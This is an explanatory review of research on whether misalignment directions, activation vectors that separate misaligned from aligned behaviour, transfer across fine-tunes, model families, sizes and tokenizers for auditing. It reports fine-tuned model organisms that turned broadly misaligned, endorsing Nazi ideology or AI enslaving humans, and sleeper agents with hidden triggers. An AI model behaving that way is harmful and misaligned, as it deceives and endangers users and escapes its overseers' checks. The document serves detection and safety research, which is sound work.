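# Can a misalignment direction found in one language model detect misalignment in another? Transfer across model families, sizes and tokenizers

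## What is a misalignment direction, and why can it not be copied into another model?

A misalignment direction is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that separates misaligned from aligned behaviour inside a language model. Researchers compute it by comparing the model's internal states in the two conditions, then use it to check whether training has made a model misbehave, and sometimes to suppress the misbehaviour. Each direction comes from one particular model, but people publish modified versions of many different models, so it would be useful if a direction from one could be used to inspect the others. Copying the vector unchanged into another model does not work, mostly for geometrical reasons.

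### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Several companies publish the weights of their language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Here, the released model is called the base model even if it has already learned to follow instructions, though many papers use that term only for models that have not. The fine-tuned version is called a derivative. It may be a complete new set of weights or an adapter, which is a small file of changes that leaves the original weights as they were. Models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as the Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 models, form a family.

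Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, having first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight open questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

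Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Models deliberately made to misbehave in this way for research are called model organisms.

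These percentages depend on how misalignment is measured. A second language model scores the answers, and under the usual rule, described by Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf also notes that the 20% rate reported by Betley and colleagues falls to 6% on their longer list of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models over thirteen fine-tuning datasets, reports that two derivatives with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes the apparently instant cure produced by a handful of well-behaved training examples largely to the length of the responses in the data. Misaligned derivatives therefore vary, and a detector built from one may miss others.

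### What a direction is and what people do with it

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to it. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called an activation, and the number of entries in an activation is the model's width. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf studied, has 48 layers and a width of 5,120, so a 20-token prompt produces 960 activations of 5,120 numbers each.

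The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect activations at one layer in a misaligned condition and in an aligned one, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{misaligned}} - \mu_{\text{aligned}}$$

Suppose a model had a width of only 2, with average activations of (4, 6) in the misaligned condition and (1, 2) in the aligned one. Subtracting the second from the first gives $v$ = (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The score of a new activation is its dot product with $u$, so the activation (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The misaligned average scores 7.2 and the aligned average 2.2. With a threshold halfway between them, at 4.7, the new activation counts as misaligned. A direction used in this way is called a probe.

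The same vector can also change behaviour. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of it from the activations while the model runs. For example, subtracting (3, 4) from (3, 5) leaves (0, 1) and lowers the score from 5.8 to 0.8. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36) in this example and always brings the score to 0. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced that to 1.30%.

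Reading and steering are separate tests, and a vector can do well on one and poorly on the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of vectors for truthfulness and for sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The best vector for reading was not the best for steering in any of the three. The best vector for reading accounts for how much activations vary within each class, while steering works better with a vector closer to the plain difference in means. Screening depends on reading, but much of the published evidence on misalignment directions comes from steering and ablation.

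### Three recipes under one name

The formula does not specify the two conditions. Researchers choose them in three ways, and call the result of each a misalignment direction, or an "evil" vector.

Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose procedure Li and colleagues re-use, work with a single fine-tuned model that misbehaves some of the time. They average its activations over its misaligned responses and subtract the average over its aligned ones. Both averages come from the same weights, so only the responses differ. This method, here called the response contrast, requires a model organism and a judge to sort the responses. Misaligned responses also differ from aligned ones in wording and subject, so the resulting vector can include some of those differences too.

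Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compares two models on the same prompts. Syed ran 115 prompts through a base model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before any answer, and subtracted the base model's average from the fine-tuned model's. This model contrast needs no judge. In four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B), the resulting direction separated the two sets of activations with 99.6% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the direction was tested on the same prompts used to compute it, and because almost any fine-tuning shifts activations somehow.

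To address the second worry, Syed applied the same procedure to a Qwen derivative trained on secure code and got 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. The control was appropriate, but a result of exactly zero is odd, because training on secure code should move the activations at least a little. An adapter that had failed to load would produce the same numbers. Syed's measure of misbehaviour is also narrow. It counts answers that contain code or refer to insecure code, mostly in response to prompts that did not call for any.

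The third recipe, the prompt contrast, needs no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the resulting directions as persona vectors, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. One instruction tells the model to be evil, and another tells it to be harmless. The model answers 20 questions under five phrasings of each instruction. For example, when asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil persona recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty. A judge discards answers that do not show the requested trait or do not make sense. The vector is the average activation over the remaining evil answers minus the average over the harmless ones, so it captures what the model does when asked to play a villain.

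Such a vector can track behaviour in a fine-tuned model. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model fine-tuned to turn evil only when a trigger appears in the prompt. With the trigger present, the model's scores on the evil vector rose sharply, and higher scores went with more evil answers. However, this model was trained directly on an evil character, which makes it an easier test than a model fine-tuned only on insecure code.

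Researchers disagree about whether playing a villain and emergent misalignment are the same thing inside the model. Li and colleagues think they are different. Their fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose base-model activations were close to those of the training data. Across four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between this distance and evilness averaged −0.75. When the base models were instead told to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Nadaf has evidence for the opposite view. He ran identical responses through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences. Removing those directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7%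 to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

The two findings are compatible, since a persona could produce the misbehaviour while closeness to the training data determines when it appears. But Nadaf's result covers only one model, and the intervention also removed the narrow behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach, so it may have stopped the model from learning much at all from the harmful data. For now, it is safest to check which contrast produced any given "misalignment direction".

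### Why a copy fails

The plainest obstacle is size. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of many small releases, four of which are enough here.

| Model | Width | Layers | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 152,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 36 | 152,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 128,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 26 | 256,000 |

A direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 entries and an activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304, so their dot product is undefined. Copying a direction between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B is a mistake that is easier to miss, because their activations have the same number of entries. The dot product can be computed, but the resulting score is meaningless.

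To see why, go back to the model of width 2, and imagine a second model that does exactly the same job with all its activations turned by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The misaligned average (4, 6) is now at (−6, 4) and the aligned average (1, 2) at (−2, 1). Score both with the old unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The misaligned average gets −3.6 + 3.2 = −0.4. The aligned average gets −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. The probe that worked perfectly in one model cannot tell the two conditions apart in the other, although the second model separates them just as widely. Turn the direction by the same 90 degrees, to (−0.8, 0.6), and the scores are 7.2 and 2.2 again. (With a turn of 180 degrees the copied probe would do worse than nothing, since misaligned cases would get the lower scores.)

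Real models have this freedom. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the argument for a block that computes $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where the two $W$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Let $Q$ be any rotation. Feed the block $Qx$ in place of $x$, and replace the weights by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $QW_{\text{out}}$. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, the new block returns

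$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,F(x),$$

the old output, rotated. Do this throughout the network and every activation changes while every answer stays the same. Training rewards only the answers, so it has no reason to settle on one set of axes. In practice the freedom is not quite complete: *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some axes do become special, an effect that earlier work attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm. That is little help to someone copying a vector, since special axes in two models need not stand for the same things.

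*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a very small model of width 512, and found that their axes were about as far apart as a random rotation would put them. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another had an average distance of 31.99 from no rotation, and the expected distance for a random rotation is 32.00. McCann also copied steering vectors for sentiment and two other contrasts from one model into the rest, where they disturbed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original.

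McCann also broke each model's activations down into a dictionary of recurring vectors. The dictionaries of different copies matched closely, with an average cosine above 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), although random rotations should have made them differ. The fitted rotations may look random partly because many of the 512 dimensions hardly vary and so provide little information for the fit. Even so, the conclusion about copying does not depend on this one paper. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.01 between a refusal direction copied from one architecture and the target model's own, which is about what two unrelated vectors would give.

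Models differ in the scale of their activations as well as the orientation of their axes. Sadeghi and Becker measured the per-dimension variance of activations within a class and got about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which are standard deviations of roughly 0.1 and 63 to 84. A threshold tuned on one model would be on the wrong scale for the other even if their axes agreed.

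The vector also has no obvious place in a model with a different number of layers. Layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen is at about the same relative depth as layer 11 of a 16-layer Llama, but the two layers may not perform the same function. *Skin-Deep* (2026) found that model families arrange the same prompts in similar patterns but separate them best at different depths. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict one model's activations from another's, for 42 pairs from seven models. For each target layer, the network drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to a single source layer made the match worse on every retrieval measure they used.

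Finally, the two models split text into tokens differently. A word that is one token in Gemma's larger vocabulary may be two or three in Llama's, so "take the activation at the last token" can pick out different pieces of the text. This is seldom a problem within a family. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 151,936 or 152,064 tokens for every Qwen2.5 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. But the vocabulary can change between generations. Llama's went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3 and 202,048 in Llama 4, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).

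### One direction, many base models

This matters for a use that Syed describes, auditing a fine-tuned model from a third party. The auditor runs a standard set of prompts through the model, computes the score along a known misalignment direction, and compares it with thresholds set on models known to be clean or misaligned. This requires one pass per prompt and a dot product.

Suppose an auditor has a single direction, computed in Qwen2.5, and wants to check derivatives of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and other models. In principle, the direction can be used directly on derivatives of the same Qwen model, because they started from the weights in which it was found and so inherit the same axes, layers and tokens. How well it works on derivatives that were trained differently has to be measured. For derivatives of other base models, the auditor can make a misaligned model organism from each base model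 and compute a new direction in it. Alternatively, the auditor can run the same texts through Qwen and the other base model, fit an activation map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, and apply the map to the Qwen direction. This avoids training a misaligned copy of every base model, but it works only if the mapped direction still detects misalignment in the other model.

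## How far does one direction reach among fine-tunes of the same base model?

Fine-tunes of the same base model can share a direction without any map between their activation spaces, so they are the easiest case for transfer. A direction that fails to transfer between them is unlikely to work when mapped to another model family.

### Three kinds of bad advice

Soligo and colleagues tested the best case for transfer in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, using derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, give some more detail on the response contrast that Soligo and colleagues used. The contrast first averages the activations over all tokens of each response, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. It excludes incoherent misaligned responses and gives a separate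 direction for every layer.

The directions that Soligo and colleagues obtained from different fine-tuning datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities that Li and colleagues describe as mostly above 0.8. The directions also transferred between the fine-tuned models. Ablating the direction found in a model fine-tuned on medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model fine-tuned on extreme-sports recommendations.

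A cosine of 0.8 has a definite meaning for a probe. Let $v$ be the target's own difference in means, $u$ a donor direction of length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Scored with $u$, the target's misaligned and aligned averages differ by

$$u\cdot\mu_{\text{misaligned}} - u\cdot\mu_{\text{aligned}} = u\cdot v = \lVert v\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The target's own direction gives a gap of $\lVert v\rVert$, so the cosine is the share of the gap that the donor direction keeps. In the earlier width-2 example, $v$ = (3, 4) and the gap was 5. A donor direction of (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$ and gives a gap of 3. If the cosine is zero, there is no gap, and if it is negative, the misaligned responses score lower on average than the aligned ones. Ablating the donor direction leaves a fraction $1-\cos^2\theta$ of the gap along the target's own direction, which is 36% when the cosine is 0.8.

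Nadaf found similar agreement with a different method, measuring how each adapter shifts the activations in three published fine-tunes of the same Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts had a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers more likely on medical prompts, and training on bad medical advice made them more likely on financial prompts, but the effect from finance to medicine was nearly five times as large.

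Nadaf also ablated the persona directions he had extracted from the unmodified model. In a model already fine-tuned from it, this removed 36% of the misalignment, while ablating random directions removed none. Soligo and colleagues got a larger reduction with a direction from a fine-tuned model, but the two experiments used different evaluations, so we can't tell from them which source of directions is better.

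The agreement may extend to the parts of the network that produce the misbehaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data and computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model at layer 23. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activation towards the direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three were among the five with the largest effect for every fine-tuned model. Three random lists of five would share at least one head only about once in a thousand tries.

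These heads also affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each derivative's top five heads with the base model's and compared the effect with that of replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
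| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one derivative into another. This restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the target's own heads had on its preference for misaligned responses. Both tests used only nine prompts. They also computed all three directions from the same responses, all written by the medical derivative, which makes the directions more likely to agree.

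A bigger limitation of all these results is that they come largely from the same three datasets, which are very similar. In each, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives bad advice in ordinary prose. The results leave open what happens when the harmful data look different.

### Different data, different direction

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on other datasets. One was the insecure code that first produced emergent misalignment, and another contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic datasets as programming exercises with the same content. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the assistant writes one that returns a sentence about recorder solos.

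| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
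| Qwen | medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The medical and aesthetic datasets have no subject in common, yet their directions agree at 0.80. The directions from the medical dataset and its code version agree at only 0.46, even though both datasets contain the same bad advice. In these models, the format of the training data influenced the direction more than the subject did.

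Such cosines could make a donor direction a weaker detector than a derivative's own direction. One measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the derivative's own direction reaches 0.95 and the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. A donor direction with a cosine of 0.80 to the derivative's own would then reach 0.91. A cosine of 0.46 would give 0.78, 0.18 would give 0.62, and −0.12 would give 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. These figures are only illustrative, since real activations spread unequally and Li and colleagues did not measure detection.

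In the Olmo derivative trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

The angle between the two directions does not easily explain the rise. Their cosine is at most 0.10 in absolute value at any layer, so removing the insecure-code direction should leave at least 99% of the gap along the medical one, and the misalignment rate should hardly change. The ablation probably removed something else the model needed to behave well. Nadaf's persona directions, for example, have a mean cosine of 0.565 with a general "assistant" direction, although removing that overlap did not change his result. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of ablating a random direction at the same layer, so the rise may have little to do with misalignment in particular. Even so, ablating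 the insecure-code direction clearly failed to treat the medical derivative.

The low cosines may also exaggerate the disagreement between directions. The code versions of the datasets produced less misalignment than the advice versions, by 52.5% on average, and a difference in means computed from fewer misaligned responses is noisier, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If a derivative trained on code misbehaves partly by writing code where none belongs, the response contrast will also pick up the difference between code and prose. Both effects could make a detector less reliable too, because an auditor would be using the same noisy and contaminated vector.

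A misalignment direction can be a mediocre detector of misalignment even in its own model. Li and colleagues took eight standard questions and either appended random tokens or paraphrased them, which changed how evil the answers were. They checked whether the score along the derivative's own misalignment direction followed these changes. Over six tests on three derivatives, the rank correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict the evilness of the answers did better in all six, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. So some of the apparent failure to transfer may come from a weakness of the difference in means itself.

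Directions also disagree among models fine-tuned on data other than code. In a draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared vectors from six derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three clusters. Two medical-advice derivatives from different teams had a cosine similarity of 0.853, which gives an idea of how much agreement to expect from the same kind of data. The finance and sports derivatives had a cosine of 0.746. The third cluster, with a cosine of 0.412, paired a derivative trained on malicious responses with one trained on helpful answers full of profanity. Between clusters, the cosines were near zero or negative, down to −0.235 for medicine and profanity.

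Hunter's separation of medical from financial advice conflicts with the 0.77 that Li and colleagues found in Olmo. The two studies used different base models. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it steered best, which was not always the same layer, and this may explain some of the disagreement. Hunter had only one training run per condition. The separation of profanity from bad advice is easier to believe because the two kinds of fine-tune behave differently, with the profane one being verbally aggressive but mostly still giving useful information. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately for this reason.

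Hunter points out that Soligo and colleagues had already found a hint of this variety within single derivatives. They produced emergent misalignment with adapters so small that each could write along only one vector. Some of these adapters caused misalignment in general, while others acted mainly in the context of the training data.

In Hunter's steering tests, vectors from the profane and malicious derivatives were 57% to 64% effective in the finance, sports and medical derivatives, but vectors from those three were only 12% to 15% effective in the profane and malicious ones. Vectors nearly at right angles to the target's own could therefore still raise misalignment, which the cosines would not have predicted. Successful steering with a vector from another model is thus weak evidence that the same vector will detect misalignment.

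A direction's reach shrinks further when the training data look harmless. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to select farm animals by sex or to share research data openly. The models then applied the same behaviour where it was inappropriate. For example, the misalignment rate on questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The rate never exceeded 2% on the usual questions for emergent misalignment.

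Some fine-tunes behave badly in only one domain, unlike those with emergent misalignment. One study used the same recipe as Soligo and colleagues to extract a direction for each of three such faults (gender, privacy and physical safety) and found the directions nearly orthogonal to one another. An auditor who receives an unknown derivative does not know which fault to look for, and there is no obvious reason to expect a direction extracted from bad medical advice to respond to these.

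### Directions that survive further training

The auditor's direction and the suspect derivative may also come from different stages of a model's training. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then trains it to follow instructions. Others may train it further on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). Each step changes the model's activations, so a direction found at an early stage might no longer work at a later one.

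Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after fine-tuning. He trained probes on four pretrained models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama-3.1, using 450 prompts. Safe and unsafe prompts shared the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. He then applied each probe unchanged to two later models, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 800,000 training samples.

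Further training had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. On held-out prompts, their AUROC started at 0.878 to 0.931 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other benchmarks, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. For the distilled models, Tsatsos compared the result with the cosine rule given above, which predicted that a probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation. The probes kept 88% to 98%, likely because some of the movement was in directions they do not use. The cosine is a rough guide, and may underestimate how much separation a probe keeps when a model has only been trained further.

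The threshold was less robust than the ranking. At the default threshold, a probe flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts when run on the pretrained models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled ones. An auditor who reuses a direction would have to reset the threshold for each new model, even within one lineage.

Harmful requests are also easier to detect than misalignment, because they are a property of the prompt, and representing what a prompt asks for remains useful to a model whatever its later training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) offer a closer parallel in their study of sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to cause harm. According to Tsatsos, their directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals when the agents shared a base model, but failed when the base models differed. Transfer is not guaranteed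 even between a base model and its fine-tune. Tsatsos cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who trained a dictionary of recurring vectors on a pretrained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and found that it reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

Persona vectors can persist over a much longer stretch of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors for evil, sycophantic and impolite behaviour were usable after 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished instruction-tuned model. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but that is far above the few hundredths typical of two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions.

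This result concerns steering. By the cosine rule, a probe from such an early checkpoint would keep less than a third of the gap. The result also depends on the model. In Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned version, while early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked.

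*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares truthfulness probes within and across model lineages. Choi and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head to tell answers supported by a given text or image from hallucinated ones, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. They then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in two models. When they compared Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each with its own versions that accept images, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.98.

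The correlations between Vicuna and its descendants dropped to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the models in each pair were tested on different datasets. In the same kind of test, Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08. The descendants correlate more strongly with Vicuna because their weights are closer to it, with an average difference in attention-head weights of about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 for Mistral.

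Mistral may still have heads sensitive to truthfulness despite the near-zero correlation. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so there is little reason for head 10 in Vicuna to do the same job as head 10 in Mistral. Choi and colleagues fitted the rotation that best aligned the two models' probes and repeated the comparison with the rotated probes, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. This suggests that the models share some structure, though much less than fine-tunes of the same base model do. The fit still matched heads by number, so it may have missed some shared structure.

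### What a donor direction brings with it

Differences in training data remain a problem even if the map between two families is perfect. Suppose that a rotation $Q$ carried Olmo's activations exactly into those of a Llama model, and that fine-tuning the two models on the same data always produced matching directions. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged:

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a\cdot b.$$

Mapped into Llama, Olmo's medical direction would therefore have a cosine of −0.04 with Llama's insecure-code direction, the same as its cosine with Olmo's own insecure-code direction. Under the earlier assumptions about spread, a detector that reached an AUROC of 0.95 with the right direction would reach about 0.47 with this one, before counting the errors a real map would add.

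An auditor would therefore do better to use several donor directions, from derivatives trained on different material such as advice or code, than to look for one universal direction. However, each extra direction adds another chance of a false alarm, and the set may not cover whatever the suspect derivative was trained on.

The same dependence complicates experiments on transfer between families. If a medical direction from Qwen fails on a Llama derivative trained on insecure code, the map between the models may be inaccurate, or the two datasets may produce different directions. Testing the medical direction on a Qwen derivative trained on insecure code would help distinguish these explanations, because that test needs no map. A success with the same data on both sides, as in Syed's cross-family experiment with insecure code, does not show whether the transferred direction would detect misalignment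 in a derivative trained on other data.

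## Do separately trained models represent concepts in the same way?

Translating a direction from Qwen into Llama only makes sense if the two models have something in common, which could mean three things. They might share concepts, so that each has an internal feature that responds to reckless advice, for example. Their geometry might match, so that the directions for reckless advice, sarcasm and medicine are at the same angles to one another in both models. And a matched direction might have the same causal effect, so that adding it changes both models' answers in the same way. Detection needs shared concepts and matching geometry, and steering also needs the same causal effect, but much of the literature measures only geometry.

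### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because larger models are more likely to find a good representation, and because training favours simple solutions.

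They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which no observation loses any information. Certain learners then end up with vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ for two observations such that, up to a constant,

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. The right-hand side depends on the world and not on the model, so every such learner gets the same dot products. Real observations do lose information. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The problem is smaller for two language models that have read much the same web text.

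A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so two models whose representations differ only by a rotation have the same table of dot products for a given set of texts. This table is called the kernel, and kernels can be compared even when the models have different widths.

### Two measures and their chance levels

Take three texts and two models of width 1, which place the texts at these points on a line:

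| | Recipe | Menu | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Model B | −4 | 1 | 3 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of each text's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over the texts. With $k = 1$, the menu is the nearest neighbour of both the recipe and the contract in each model. The menu's nearest neighbour is the recipe in model A and the contract in model B. The models have the same nearest neighbour for two of the three texts, so the overlap is 2/3.

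Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the distances as well. It subtracts each model's average activation, computes the kernels $K_A$ and $K_B$, and takes the cosine between them as if each were one long list of numbers:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_B(i,j)^2}}.$$

For models of width 1 this is just the squared correlation between the two rows of the table, (23/26)² = 0.78.

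These high scores mean little because there are only three texts. If we shuffle model B's labels into each of the six possible orders, both measures average exactly 0.5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance level of neighbour overlap as $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ texts and $k$ neighbours, and that of CKA as $\sqrt{d_A d_B}/(n-1)$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which each model's activations vary. With 1,024 texts and ten neighbours, chance overlap is about 0.01. With the same number of texts, chance CKA is 0.29 for two unrelated models with 300 effective dimensions each, and it rises with the number of dimensions.

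Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap. On captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### The critics and a reply

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size explains part of the apparent convergence. Wider models score higher by chance on CKA, a measure of similarity between representations. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and researchers often report the highest similarity between any pair of layers, which rises with the number of pairs even when the models are unrelated.

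Their correction shuffles the pairing of inputs many times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then count only the part of a score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances.

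Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that separately trained models agree even on which items are nearest neighbours. When they enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few candidates, two models can have the same nearest neighbour because the pool contains nothing closer.

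Pairs of models of the same kind did much better in these tests, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models from different families ranked the similarities among detailed captions of images from the same category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. So the strongest criticism of the hypothesis is about images and text, and the same work provides good evidence that language models agree with each other.

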